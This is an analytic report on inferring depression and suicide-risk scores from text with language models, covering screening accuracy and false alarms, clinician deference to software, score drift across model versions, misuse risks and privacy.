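The last row is unrealistically good. Only 83 people in the test had real totals below 10, and the model happened to give none of them an estimate of 20 or more. With so few people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 or 4%, which would mean about 30 false alarms. The row for 15 is based on only six wrongly flagged people, so its number of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 135.

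Tieleman and colleagues defend the low specificity by arguing that missing a case is generally more harmful than a false alarm. How much more harmful it must be to justify a lower cut-off depends on the group. In the general population, lowering the cut-off from 15 to 10 finds 28 more depressed people but adds 259 false alarms, about nine for each extra case. Among the help-seekers, the same change finds 224 more and adds only 58 false alarms. A cut-off that suits a mental-health app may therefore be far too low for a family doctor's whole patient list.

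### Applying a score to new people

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new group, which they often don't. In the Ash test, the model flagged 125 of the 127 people with severe symptoms but 78 of the 92 with moderate ones. Depressed people in a general population are more likely to have moderate symptoms than those in the test, so the model would probably miss more than 8 of the 100. It might also raise somewhat fewer false alarms, because it flagged people with minimal symptoms less often than people with mild ones.

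A change in what people write about could matter much more. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had filled in the PHQ-8. Even among those who scored 10 or more, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health. The best model for identifying these people had an AUC of 0.591. It found 49% of them, and 34% of its flags were correct, compared with 25% for random flagging.

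That model relied on counts of different types of words, and a fine-tuned language model might do better. But someone who mostly asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets gives any model little evidence about their mental health. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their results are too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories.

When researchers apply a suicide prediction tool to a new population, they test it again in a separate study. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) took a tool developed with Swedish population registers and tested it on people who had come to a large English hospital after self-harm. A company that wants to sell an inferred score to a new kind of customer should do the same.

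### Predicting suicide

Suicide is so rare that even fairly accurate models are nearly always wrong when they flag someone. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models and found that most classified people well overall, but for most of them, 1% or fewer of the people flagged went on to die by suicide.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of people, the models that predicted suicide had an average sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. The table applies these figures to a million people in each of three populations, using the paper's yearly suicide rates.

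| Population | Suicides in a year | Flagged beforehand | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 100 | 45 | 55 | 49,995 | 0.09% |
| After a stay in a psychiatric hospital | 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,750 | 49,750 | 4% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm | 20,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 49,000 | 16% |

In the general population, about one flag in 1,100 is right. So few are right because the base rate is low; a flag from these models still multiplies the odds by about 9, compared with 2.6 for the Ash model. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) quote a calculation for a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity. If everyone in the United States took it, only 1.3% of the positive results would be right.

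Prediction is harder still over shorter periods, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. For patients just discharged from a psychiatric hospital, Teismann and colleagues estimate 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, 220 over a month and roughly 4,600 over a single day. A chatbot company deciding whether to call an ambulance tonight has to make a single-day prediction.

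Overall accuracy can conceal missed cases. In *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, three models were 95–96% accurate but identified only 30–34% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide. The published figures imply that about 2.7% of the adolescents had attempted suicide, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about 97% accurate.

Study design can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Some researchers select a group of people who harmed themselves and a comparison group who didn't, often in equal numbers. In the studies of self-harm that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, this design gave an average sensitivity of 82%, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups.

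### What a weak prediction is good for

Some researchers think prediction models can still be useful despite these numbers. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models, of which only 14 had been tested on new data and five performed well. They argue that services with limited resources have to decide who gets help first, and that without a model they rely on clinicians' judgement. That judgement is not very accurate either. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, clinicians' predictions had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 within six months.

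A flag can also be useful when the feared event is unlikely. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* scored visits to mental health specialists for suicide risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Within 90 days of these visits, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. At that level of risk, it is reasonable to phone a patient, but restricting their freedom would be hard to justify.

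Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation that supports this distinction. At a specificity of 95%, contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the model's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. The average model meets both thresholds. They object that more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die would get nothing, because the model had rated them as low risk. They would rather assess every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer all of them aftercare that has been shown to work.

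These positions conflict mainly when a hospital uses the score to decide who gets help at all. It could offer aftercare to everyone and still use a model to decide whom to call first. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against using risk categories to decide who gets treatment after self-harm or who can go home. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that NICE's review of the models included only two studies, but even a better model would leave many people who need treatment in the low-risk category.

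### Language models and suicidal thoughts

Most tests of language models instead measure how well they recognise risk that someone has already described. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, turned the experiences of 180 people into short case descriptions and gave them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old. The models were good at detecting suicidality, partner violence and substance misuse, though they did worst on suicidality. All the participants had been through one of these problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often the models would raise false alarms in a group where most people haven't. The study also excluded anyone who was in crisis at the time.

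*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez et al., 2026) reviews 18 studies and reports correlations of up to 0.96 between language models and expert clinicians in assessing suicide risk. But two of the suicide studies in the review used hypothetical cases instead of human participants. One of them used 24 scenarios to test whether three models could judge the best way to respond to a suicidal person. All three rated responses as more appropriate than experts did.

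Suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicide, so a flag for such thoughts can often be right. Among Ash users, 61% reported them. But detecting suicidal thoughts doesn't predict a death. Teismann and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 80,000 people who had answered the PHQ-9. Of those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, about 10 in 3,000 died by suicide over four years, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who reported none. The thoughts deserve attention because the person is suffering now, whether or not they ever act on them. An operator should therefore describe such a flag as a sign of possible distress and avoid the word "risk", which suggests a forecast.

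### People flagged by mistake

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. The Ash study did not test this. The clearest accounts of harm come from suicide risk assessment in hospitals and clinics. According to Teismann and colleagues, clinicians may postpone trauma treatment for patients they label high-risk, restrict their movements, or deny them some services. About 95% of these patients will not die by suicide. Some of them may still be in serious distress and benefit from help, but the label can keep them from getting treatment they need.

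*Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most of the people its model wrongly flagged had many strong risk factors, and it recommends reaching out to them too. This is a good reason to worry less about false alarms when the flag comes from hospital records of real problems and leads to an offer of support. It is a weaker reason when the flag comes from a depression score inferred from text, because the model may have flagged someone for a topic, a figure of speech or a writing style.

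Screening may also make people more guarded. Teismann and colleagues report that 50–60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't tell anyone. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that some people may confide in a chatbot because telling a person feels risky. If they learn that a sad message can lead to a phone call or a forced assessment, they may stop writing such messages. They would then lose a place to talk, and the model would miss more cases than its measured sensitivity suggests, because it was tested when users had less reason to hide anything. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for inferred scores.

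Asking about suicide doesn't necessarily drive people away, since many suicidal patients want to talk about their thoughts in detail. Teismann and colleagues cite an initial study in which suicidal thoughts declined more after patients told the story of their crisis than after a standard risk assessment.

### People the system misses

A missed case does the most damage when someone treats the lack of a flag as a sign that the person is well. In the first table, the model leaves 192 of the 1,000 help-seekers unflagged, and 64 of those 192 are depressed. If a clinic moved all 192 to the bottom of its waiting list, it would delay care for the 64 who are depressed.

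Something similar already happens with suicide risk. Teismann and colleagues say that clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide in patients rated as low-risk. Yet in one meta-analysis they describe, 44% of the psychiatric patients who died by suicide had not been in the high-risk group. In another, 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves had been rated as not at risk by clinicians. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment gives staff false reassurance and distracts them from basic care, such as seeing every self-harm patient promptly.

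If an app scores people who would otherwise get no assessment, those it misses are no worse off, provided nobody tells them they are fine. But if a clinic replaces its questionnaires with software that estimates the answers, it may miss people it used to find. An operator can reduce the danger by never showing a "low" result and by keeping every other route to help open, including for people who simply say they feel unwell.

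### People who need help

A correct flag is useful only if it leads to care. In the general population of 1,000, the Ash model would flag 416 people. A service with 20 assessment appointments a week would need about five months to see them all, and 324 of the appointments would go to people who aren't depressed. People already on the waiting list, including those who had asked for help themselves, would wait longer.

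Finding more cases doesn't help much if treatment is in short supply, and many services have no spare appointments. Morales Gil and colleagues report that the average wait for a first psychiatric assessment can exceed 60 days in many European health systems, and that more than half of people with symptoms of a mental disorder don't get a timely evaluation.

Spittal and colleagues compared suicide prediction models with 12 standard criteria for a screening programme. The models met one criterion, which requires that researchers adequately understand how common the problem is and whom it affects. They partly met another, which requires an agreed course of action after a positive result. The unmet criteria included timely access to every part of the programme, acceptability, and evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. Anyone proposing to screen people with inferred depression scores should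 be able to explain how their programme measures up to the same criteria.

### Whether depression screening improves health

National bodies disagree about whether screening everyone for depression does any good, even with a well-tested questionnaire. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it in 2016 where systems existed for accurate diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, and did so again in 2023. The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended routine screening. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, in *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025), strongly recommends against screening all adults using a questionnaire with a cut-off, because the evidence suggests little or no effect on health.

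The disagreement is partly about which trials count. The evidence review for the 2023 US recommendation pooled eight randomised trials with about 10,000 participants. After six to 12 months, the odds of depression were 40% lower in the groups offered screening programmes, but many of these programmes also included other help. If only the screened patients get extra support from a nurse, the trial can't show whether the questionnaire or the nurse made the difference. The pooled result is therefore good evidence for screening combined with extra care, but much weaker evidence for the questionnaire alone.

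The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care rates the certainty of its evidence as very low. A strong recommendation against screening everyone makes sense on such weak evidence only if the burden of proof falls on those who want to screen. That seems right for a programme that would take up time in millions of appointments, but it also means the recommendation doesn't prove screening useless. The task force's clinician summary of *Depression in Adults (update)* also excludes people who are seeking services because of symptoms of depression, which could describe many users of a mental-health chatbot.

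The US position could still change. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US task force, with eight new members, held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. It discussed a draft on perinatal depression, which occurs during pregnancy or after birth. The outcome matters because most US insurers must fully cover services that the task force grades A or B.

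These recommendations all concern questionnaires, but they also matter for inferred scores. A perfect model would give each person the same total they would have got on the PHQ-9. If giving everyone the PHQ-9 doesn't improve their health, these estimates shouldn't either, unless they reach people the questionnaire misses or arrive early enough to change their care. Developers who claim these advantages should test them in a trial that measures whether people get better and makes the same treatment available to both groups.

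### When a flag leads only to a question

The best argument for screening with inferred scores is that depression is common, disabling and often overlooked, while a flag may lead only to a gentle question. Suppose the app invites each of the 416 flagged people to fill in a PHQ-9. If they all agree and answer honestly, the questionnaire identifies the 324 false alarms and takes each person a few minutes. No doctor's appointments are wasted on the false alarms, and nobody has been given a label.

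This defence holds only if the question is optional and goes only to the person concerned, and if help is available for those who want it. It also depends on how often people see the question. Sehgal and colleagues warn that users may dismiss prompts that appear in every conversation about health, and suggest offering them only when someone discloses an unusual amount.

But if the question is harmless, the app could ask everyone. Asking all 1,000 people would find all 100 who are depressed, while asking only the 416 flagged people would find 92 and miss eight. For a single screening, saving the other 584 people a few minutes is a poor reason to analyse anyone's private conversations.

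The model is more useful when people would otherwise have to fill in the questionnaire every week, because they tire of it and drop out. Even then, someone who has stopped answering questionnaires may also ignore one sent because the model flagged them. A trial could settle this by sending questionnaires to one group when the model flags someone and to another at fixed intervals, then counting how many people in each group answer, get treatment and recover.

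## Using scores in clinical care

Inferred scores are better suited to a clinic than to the general population, because a clinic's patients have asked for help and a clinician who doubts a score can talk to the patient. Suppose an outpatient clinic wants software that, after every appointment, estimates how depressed the patient is and stores the number in their record. The clinic must decide what the software estimates, who sees the result and when, and what happens if the estimate is wrong.

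In measurement-based care, clinicians measure symptoms regularly and use the results to adjust treatment. A patient and doctor relying on memory may not notice that a drug has done nothing for three months, but a row of unchanged scores makes it obvious. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that measurement-based care improves outcomes. Yet fewer than 20% of mental health providers practise it, and as few as 5% do so at every session. Software that scored the notes clinicians already write would remove much of the extra work of measuring symptoms.

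Filling in a questionnaire gives patients a chance to think about the past two weeks and raise concerns with the clinician. A score inferred by a language model skips that step, so a clinic can't assume it would bring the same benefit.

Psychiatric News' *Patients are more likely to continue antidepressants* (2026) describes a trial of PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that helps choose an antidepressant. Patients whose drug was chosen with the tool were more likely to keep taking it. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision tool reduces antidepressant dropout*, the researchers acknowledge that missing data and the lack of a double-blind design may have affected the result. PETRUSHKA doesn't infer depression from text, but the clinic should want the same kind of evidence for its scores, because the trial measured what patients did after the tool was used.

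### Seven principles

Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing ELLIPS*, list ethical questions for people who build systems that infer psychiatric conditions from language. They take three principles from the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics from the 1970s, and four from Heather Douglas's work on the ethics of science. The table applies these principles to the clinic.

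| Principle | What it requires | A question for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Let people make informed decisions for themselves | Do patients know that software scores them, and how often it is wrong? |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm and seek the greatest benefit | What happens to a patient whose score is wrong? |
| Justice | Share benefits and burdens fairly | Does the score work equally well for patients of every background? |
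| Responsible scientific inference | Weigh the consequences of errors | Does the software show how uncertain a score is? |
| Credit allocation | Use and credit knowledge from every relevant field | Does the score reflect what psychiatrists know about depression? |
| Transparency | Let others check the evidence | Can outsiders test the software? |
| Social responsibility | Consider the effects on society | Could someone else use the scores to profile patients? |

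ELLIPS doesn't specify which answers are good enough. For example, it says developers should test for differences between groups, but it sets no limit on how large a difference can be. Its principles can also conflict, since outsiders could check the software most easily with transcripts that patients want to keep private. The clinic will have to decide these questions itself, preferably before buying the software.

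### Symptoms or diagnoses

Rocca and colleagues argue that software should usually estimate symptoms, or other traits that matter across several conditions, and leave the diagnosis to clinicians. People with different diagnoses can share many symptoms, and people with the same diagnosis can have very different ones. One paper they cite is titled "636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder". Models that distinguish patients with one clear diagnosis from healthy people also do much worse at telling several diagnoses apart, as Hansen and colleagues found with Danish speakers.

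Another argument for scoring symptoms rather than diagnoses is that it leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. A psychiatrist can combine an estimate of sleep problems with the patient's history, whereas a model's diagnosis is an alternative to the psychiatrist's own. Diagnoses are also easier to misuse. In their discussion of autism, Rocca and colleagues warn that an employer could screen people in job interviews with a model that infers diagnoses.

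These arguments favour scoring individual symptoms, but they don't make the scores accurate. GPT-4 often had to guess symptoms that people's essays didn't mention, and a list of nine guesses can look more informative than a single guess. The software should leave a symptom blank when it has no evidence about it.

The clinic should also check whether the software uses the symptoms it finds to suggest a diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that underlines descriptions of autism-related behaviour in children's records, counts the behaviours and displays a suggested diagnosis above them. A clinic that only wants help finding symptoms could switch off the suggested diagnosis.

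### Scoring severity from clinical notes

Li, Zirikly and colleagues tested a task close to the intended clinical use, with psychiatrists' notes on patients with major depression at two Johns Hopkins hospitals. Three psychiatrists and GPT-4o read the same 77 notes and rated each patient on the Clinical Global Impression–Severity scale, which runs from 1 (not ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill patients). The scale gives a single rating of how ill the person is now, so it doesn't show which symptoms are responsible.

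The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One psychiatrist with another | 0.77–0.78 |
| GPT-4o with the psychiatrists' average | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 with the psychiatrists' average | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o with the average, longer notes | 0.92 |
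| GPT-4o with the average, shorter notes | 0.72 |

Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings removes some of their random differences, which makes the average easier to agree with than any one psychiatrist. The 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o rates patients better than a psychiatrist does, but it is still a strong result. GPT-4o differed from the average on 31 of the 77 notes, but by more than one point on only one. It rated 22 notes too high and nine too low. The overestimates often came with mentions of anxiety.

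A psychiatrist had already examined each patient and described the illness in the note, so GPT-4o mostly had to recover the psychiatrist's judgement. This is much easier than scoring a diary, but it also means the score is unlikely to reveal a problem the psychiatrist missed. Li, Zirikly and colleagues did not compare the ratings with a direct examination or with the PHQ-9.

Another problem is that clinicians copy text from earlier notes and edit it. In half of the notes, more than 81% of the words came from earlier ones. GPT-4o agreed with the psychiatrists about equally well whether a note contained more or less copied text. But they all read the same notes, so a note that still mentioned last month's insomnia after it had resolved could mislead them all. The clinic could check for this by asking some clinicians to rate patients at the end of the appointment, before the software scores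 the notes.

In this study, shorter notes were those under about 1,000 words. Li, Zirikly and colleagues suggest a minimum length and human review when a note contains little information. A clinic will probably need both, since a busy clinician's notes may well be short.

### What practitioners accepted and rejected

Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026) asked mental health practitioners to help design the system described in *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*. Six practitioners reviewed the first version and eight others reviewed a revised one. Each marked the symptoms in five online posts by hand, then compared their markings with the system's output.

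The therapists liked short lists of symptoms in the client's own words. Several wanted one before a first session so they could ask fewer routine questions and spend more time on therapy. Some also said the system had found symptoms they had overlooked.

The practitioners were much less happy with the system's judgements of severity and risk. The researchers had defined severity by counting symptoms, with five meaning mild depression, six or seven moderate, and more than seven severe. One practitioner objected that four or five symptoms combined with loneliness could be severe. Others said that fleeting thoughts of suicide don't always mean high risk. The revised system labelled one statement as a risk, but a practitioner thought it was about taking medication. That practitioner would have trusted the system if it had left out risk.

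The practitioners asked to see the original sentence behind each risk label. They also wanted the system to distinguish thoughts of suicide from plans and immediate intent, and past danger from current danger. These requests are sensible, and the clinic could write them into its contract with the supplier. But the study had only 14 practitioners, who judged posts by strangers, and it didn't test whether the system improved anyone's care. Some said the system had found symptoms they had missed, but they had just seen its answers and may have been too ready to agree.

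### Do clinicians follow wrong output?

The usual answer to worries about errors is that a clinician makes the final decision. That protects patients only if clinicians notice the errors.

The largest experiment in psychiatry concerns treatment recommendations. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. In some cases, they saw a recommendation presented as a machine-learning model's output. Experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

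| What the clinicians saw | Average score of the chosen drug |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| Wrong recommendation with the patient features behind it | 0.262 |

Wrong recommendations made clinicians' choices worse, while the small gain from correct ones could be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence hardly changed. Showing clinicians the patient features behind a wrong recommendation didn't help and may have done harm, although the difference from a wrong recommendation with no explanation (0.298) was not statistically significant.

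With recommendations, the clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they achieved without any. Following every recommendation would have given 0.667. They ignored a lot of good advice but still followed some bad advice.

In the autism study, 21 clinicians judged real children's records, and the tool's suggestion was wrong in ten of the decisions made with its help. Trainees made four of those ten decisions and got them all wrong, while fully trained clinicians made six and got four right. These numbers are very small. In one case, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the record stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not, and four of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion gave the wrong answer. So did three of the six who read the record without the tool, which shows how easily people miss something in a long record. Leroy and colleagues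 also found that clinicians were about as confident when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

Larger effects have appeared outside psychiatry. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and a clinic's software could build trust in the same way by giving correct results for months.

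Clinicians' deference to AI advice varies a lot between settings. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a mostly nursing group accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI advice much less.

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they couldn't. That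 difference could be chance, but the 39% shows that counting every match as deference overstates how often doctors defer. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62% to 75%.

None of these experiments tested a depression score inferred from text. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* notes that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited, and warns that clinicians may defer to the software in practice while remaining formally responsible. The clinic should expect some deference, especially from trainees.

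### Who sees the score, and when

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, is closer to the clinic's situation because it involved numerical estimates. The pathologists first made their own estimate, then made another while looking at an AI system's figure. They moved towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their own, and gave it almost as much weight as their first estimate. Time pressure made the effect stronger.

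Suppose a psychiatrist would put a patient at 12 on the PHQ-9 scale, the software says 6, and the psychiatrist gives both equal weight:

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9

The patient's score has dropped below the usual cut-off of 10 because of a software error. Asking clinicians to record their own rating first wouldn't prevent this, since the pathologists also did this. But the record would then show the original score of 12, and a colleague could ask why it changed.

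The practitioners in the design study wanted the system's summary before the session, which conflicts with this advice. The clinic could show clinicians the patient's own words before the session and withhold the score until they have entered their own rating. Quotations can also mislead if the software picks the wrong ones, so clinicians need the full text too. Patients should be able to see the score, ideally with the clinician there to explain that it is an estimate.

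*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, which describes the assistant Psypilot, recommends presenting output as a draft and requiring clinicians to confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. Clinicians can easily confirm a score without reading it, so the clinic should count how often they change one. In the Johns Hopkins test, GPT-4o's rating differed from the psychiatrists' average on 40% of notes, so clinicians who change only 1% of scores are probably not checking them.

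### Who answers an alert

If the software sends alerts, the clinic must name the person who answers them and decide what happens at night and during holidays. An alert that nobody reads until Monday may be worse than none if the patient believes someone is watching. The person on duty should receive the sentence that triggered the alert and speak to the patient before doing anything else.

Clinicians can also come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Software that reads a clinician's notes won't flag a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from the clinician. Staff should therefore keep asking about suicide as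 they did before the clinic bought the software.

### How a patient contests a score

A strong reason to choose a model that links each item score to a passage in the notes is that patients can then dispute specific errors. If the record shows that the software gave 3 points for sleep because of the words "hasn't been sleeping", the patient can explain that the note was about her baby. She couldn't make such a specific correction if the model gave only a total, such as 14.

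One practitioner in the study by Alotaibi and colleagues suggested letting patients review the summary and agree with or dispute it before it informs any decision. The clinic could do this at the start of the next appointment. If the patient disagrees, the clinician could ask the questionnaire's questions directly and use those answers for care. The clinic should keep the disputed estimate in a separate log for counting errors, but stop showing it as the patient's current score.

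Sometimes the patient will be wrong, for instance about how much they drink. Clinicians can still record what they observed and why it worries them, but they should present this as their own finding and not cite the software as independent support. Patients also need a say in whether the software scores them at all.

### When the model changes

Suppliers often replace their models, and a new model can change scores. In Lin's study of 189 interviews, switching to another model reversed a median of 35% of screening decisions. Running one of the models in compressed form on different software, with the same prompts, reversed 21%. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones reversed a median of 5%, but up to 37% in some set-ups.

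Lin also tested a fix, using interviews with 40 people with known questionnaire totals to discard the weakest set-ups and choose new cut-offs, so that each remaining set-up flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy for everyone else rose from 61% to 75%, and two set-ups now disagreed on 20% of people instead of 40%. Using 80 people instead of 40 didn't reduce the disagreement further.

A clinic can reset a cut-off with 40 patients, but that is too few to check how many cases the model misses. If 30% of them score 10 or more, as in Lin's sample, the clinic has 12 cases. A model that finds 10 of the 12 could have a true sensitivity from about 55% to 95%.

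A correction also has to suit the data it is applied to. Lin subtracted the average over-rating in the first interviews from the scores in 86 new ones, which had an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. The median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had scored 10 or more. The clinic should therefore repeat its checks after any change to the model, prompt, transcription or note template, and when it starts treating a different group of patients. Regulators may require more if the software counts as a medical device.

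Trends in a patient's scores need extra care because a model update can change the scores. If a score rises from 9 to 12 in the week of an update, the clinician can't tell whether the patient or the model has changed. Scoring the old notes again with the new model would show which, so the clinic should store the model version and the source text with every score.

### Misuse, documented and feared

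The clinic could also use a reasonably accurate score for the wrong purpose. Some steps towards such misuse are well documented, while others are still only feared.

| Misuse | Documented | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| The score replaces the interview | Clinicians follow some wrong software output in experiments | Clinics cut interviews short because a score is available |
| The score rations care | Clinicians deny some services to patients they label high-risk for suicide | Clinics turn patients away because of an inferred score |
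| Someone tunes severity for money | Changes to prompts and models shift scores | Clinics or insurers exploit this for billing or eligibility |
| A guess becomes a finding | Clinicians copy much of their text from old notes | Inferred scores spread through records without their label |

Software that scores notes depends on the interview for its evidence. If clinicians ask less because they expect a score, their notes will contain less, and GPT-4o's agreement with psychiatrists was lower on shorter notes. Replacing the interview would still be tempting for a clinic with a long waiting list. The practitioners who wanted to shorten first sessions had a good purpose, and a patient may be glad not to repeat everything.

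Rationing of care is already partly documented, since Teismann and colleagues describe clinicians doing it with their own risk labels. One practitioner in the design study suggested that a system like this could help therapists decide whether to take on a client. Another wanted it to keep suicidal clients away from trainees. This could protect clients, but the same practitioner warned that fully automatic allocation might send a high-risk client to someone without enough training. A manager should match clients with therapists after a conversation with the client, and nobody should lose their place because of an inferred score.

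Clinics and insurers could easily choose prompts that benefit them financially. Suppose an insurer paid for a treatment only if the patient's score was 15 or more. A clinic could try several reasonable-looking prompts on old notes and keep the one that gave the most patients a qualifying score. An insurer that ran the software could save money by keeping the one that gave the fewest. In Lin's study, reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. People can exaggerate on a questionnaire too, but then the patient at least knows what they answered. The best protection is to keep inferred scores out of payment and eligibility decisions. If that isn't possible, the clinic and insurer should agree on the model and prompt in advance and let an outsider rerun a sample.

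The last misuse can happen without bad intentions. A clinician pastes "PHQ-9: 14" into a note without mentioning that software estimated it, and the next clinician copies the line forward. A year later, the score looks like the result of a questionnaire the patient filled in. The software may then read the old 14 in the latest note and treat it as evidence for a new score. To prevent this, the clinic should store estimates in a separate field that shows their source, date and model version, never call them PHQ-9 results, and remove them from any text the software scores.

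## Privacy and consent when mental states are inferred

A model can produce a depression score from a person's diary, messages to a friend or requests to a chatbot for advice. Unlike patients in a clinic, who expect an assessment, people writing in these settings have agreed only to a narrower use of their words.

### Inference and disclosure

People who tell someone that they are depressed choose the listener, the moment and the words. Suppose a diarist writes only that they woke at four and missed choir practice. If a model estimates a PHQ-9 depression score of 12 from that entry, it creates information that the diarist never disclosed and may not know exists. The diarist might be happy to show a friend the entry but unwilling to share the score.

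A company can use a language model to score the moods of a million people without any of them noticing, and can keep the results for years. Friends also infer each other's moods without asking permission, but a person can usually tell from a friend's reaction what the friend has concluded, and can correct any mistake.

It is also much easier to avoid mentioning a symptom than to control how one writes. *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention* followed teenagers for 12 months and recorded what they typed on their own phones. Among those who had recovered from depression, the use of words like "I" and "me" predicted the risk of another episode. Hardly anyone knows how often they type these words, which makes this sign of risk very hard to conceal.

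An inferred score can do harm whether it is right or wrong. Onysk and Huys worry that an employer could use staff messages to predict who will take sick leave for mental-health reasons, and then make those employees redundant. If the 1,000 people in the general-population example were the employer's staff, 416 people could lose their jobs, because the Ash model would flag 92 correctly and 324 by mistake. Greater accuracy would solve only part of the problem, since a perfect model would not flag the 324 but would expose all 100 employees with depression.

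The 324 employees would also find it hard to show that they are not depressed, because an employee who was hiding depression would deny it too.

### The setting in which people shared the information

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that each social setting has norms about what people reveal there and who may pass it on to whom. If a patient tells a doctor about heavy drinking, the doctor follows the norms of medicine by telling a liver specialist but breaks them by telling the patient's boss, although the information is the same. On this view, asking whether information is public or private isn't enough to judge whether sharing it violates privacy.

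Inferring a score can break these norms because it changes the kind of information, from a remark about sleep to an estimate of depression, and often brings in a recipient the writer never had in mind.

Public posts are the hardest case for her view, since the writer let anyone read them. Someone who writes "I've been depressed since March" on an open forum has disclosed their depression. But a parent who complains about sleepless nights on a forum for new parents expects sympathy and tips. Collecting ten years of such posts and scoring them produces a mental-health assessment that no reader of the forum had, so the posts being public doesn't settle whether the score is acceptable.

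Privacy norms for chatbot conversations are still forming. They depend on whether a chatbot is more like a therapist, a diary or a search engine, and users may disagree about that. The purpose of the service helps in judging whether an assessment is appropriate. People open a mental-health app to talk about how they feel, so an assessment is at least close to what they came for. But Sehgal and colleagues found that even people with high depression scores use ChatGPT mostly for other things, and scoring those conversations would be much further from anything they asked for.

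Therapy transcripts are the most sensitive of the three, but scoring them can also best match what people expect. Clients expect a therapist to draw conclusions about their depression, so a score that only the client and therapist see follows the norms of therapy, provided the client agreed to the recording and the software. The therapist's software company would violate those norms if it used the score to sell something.

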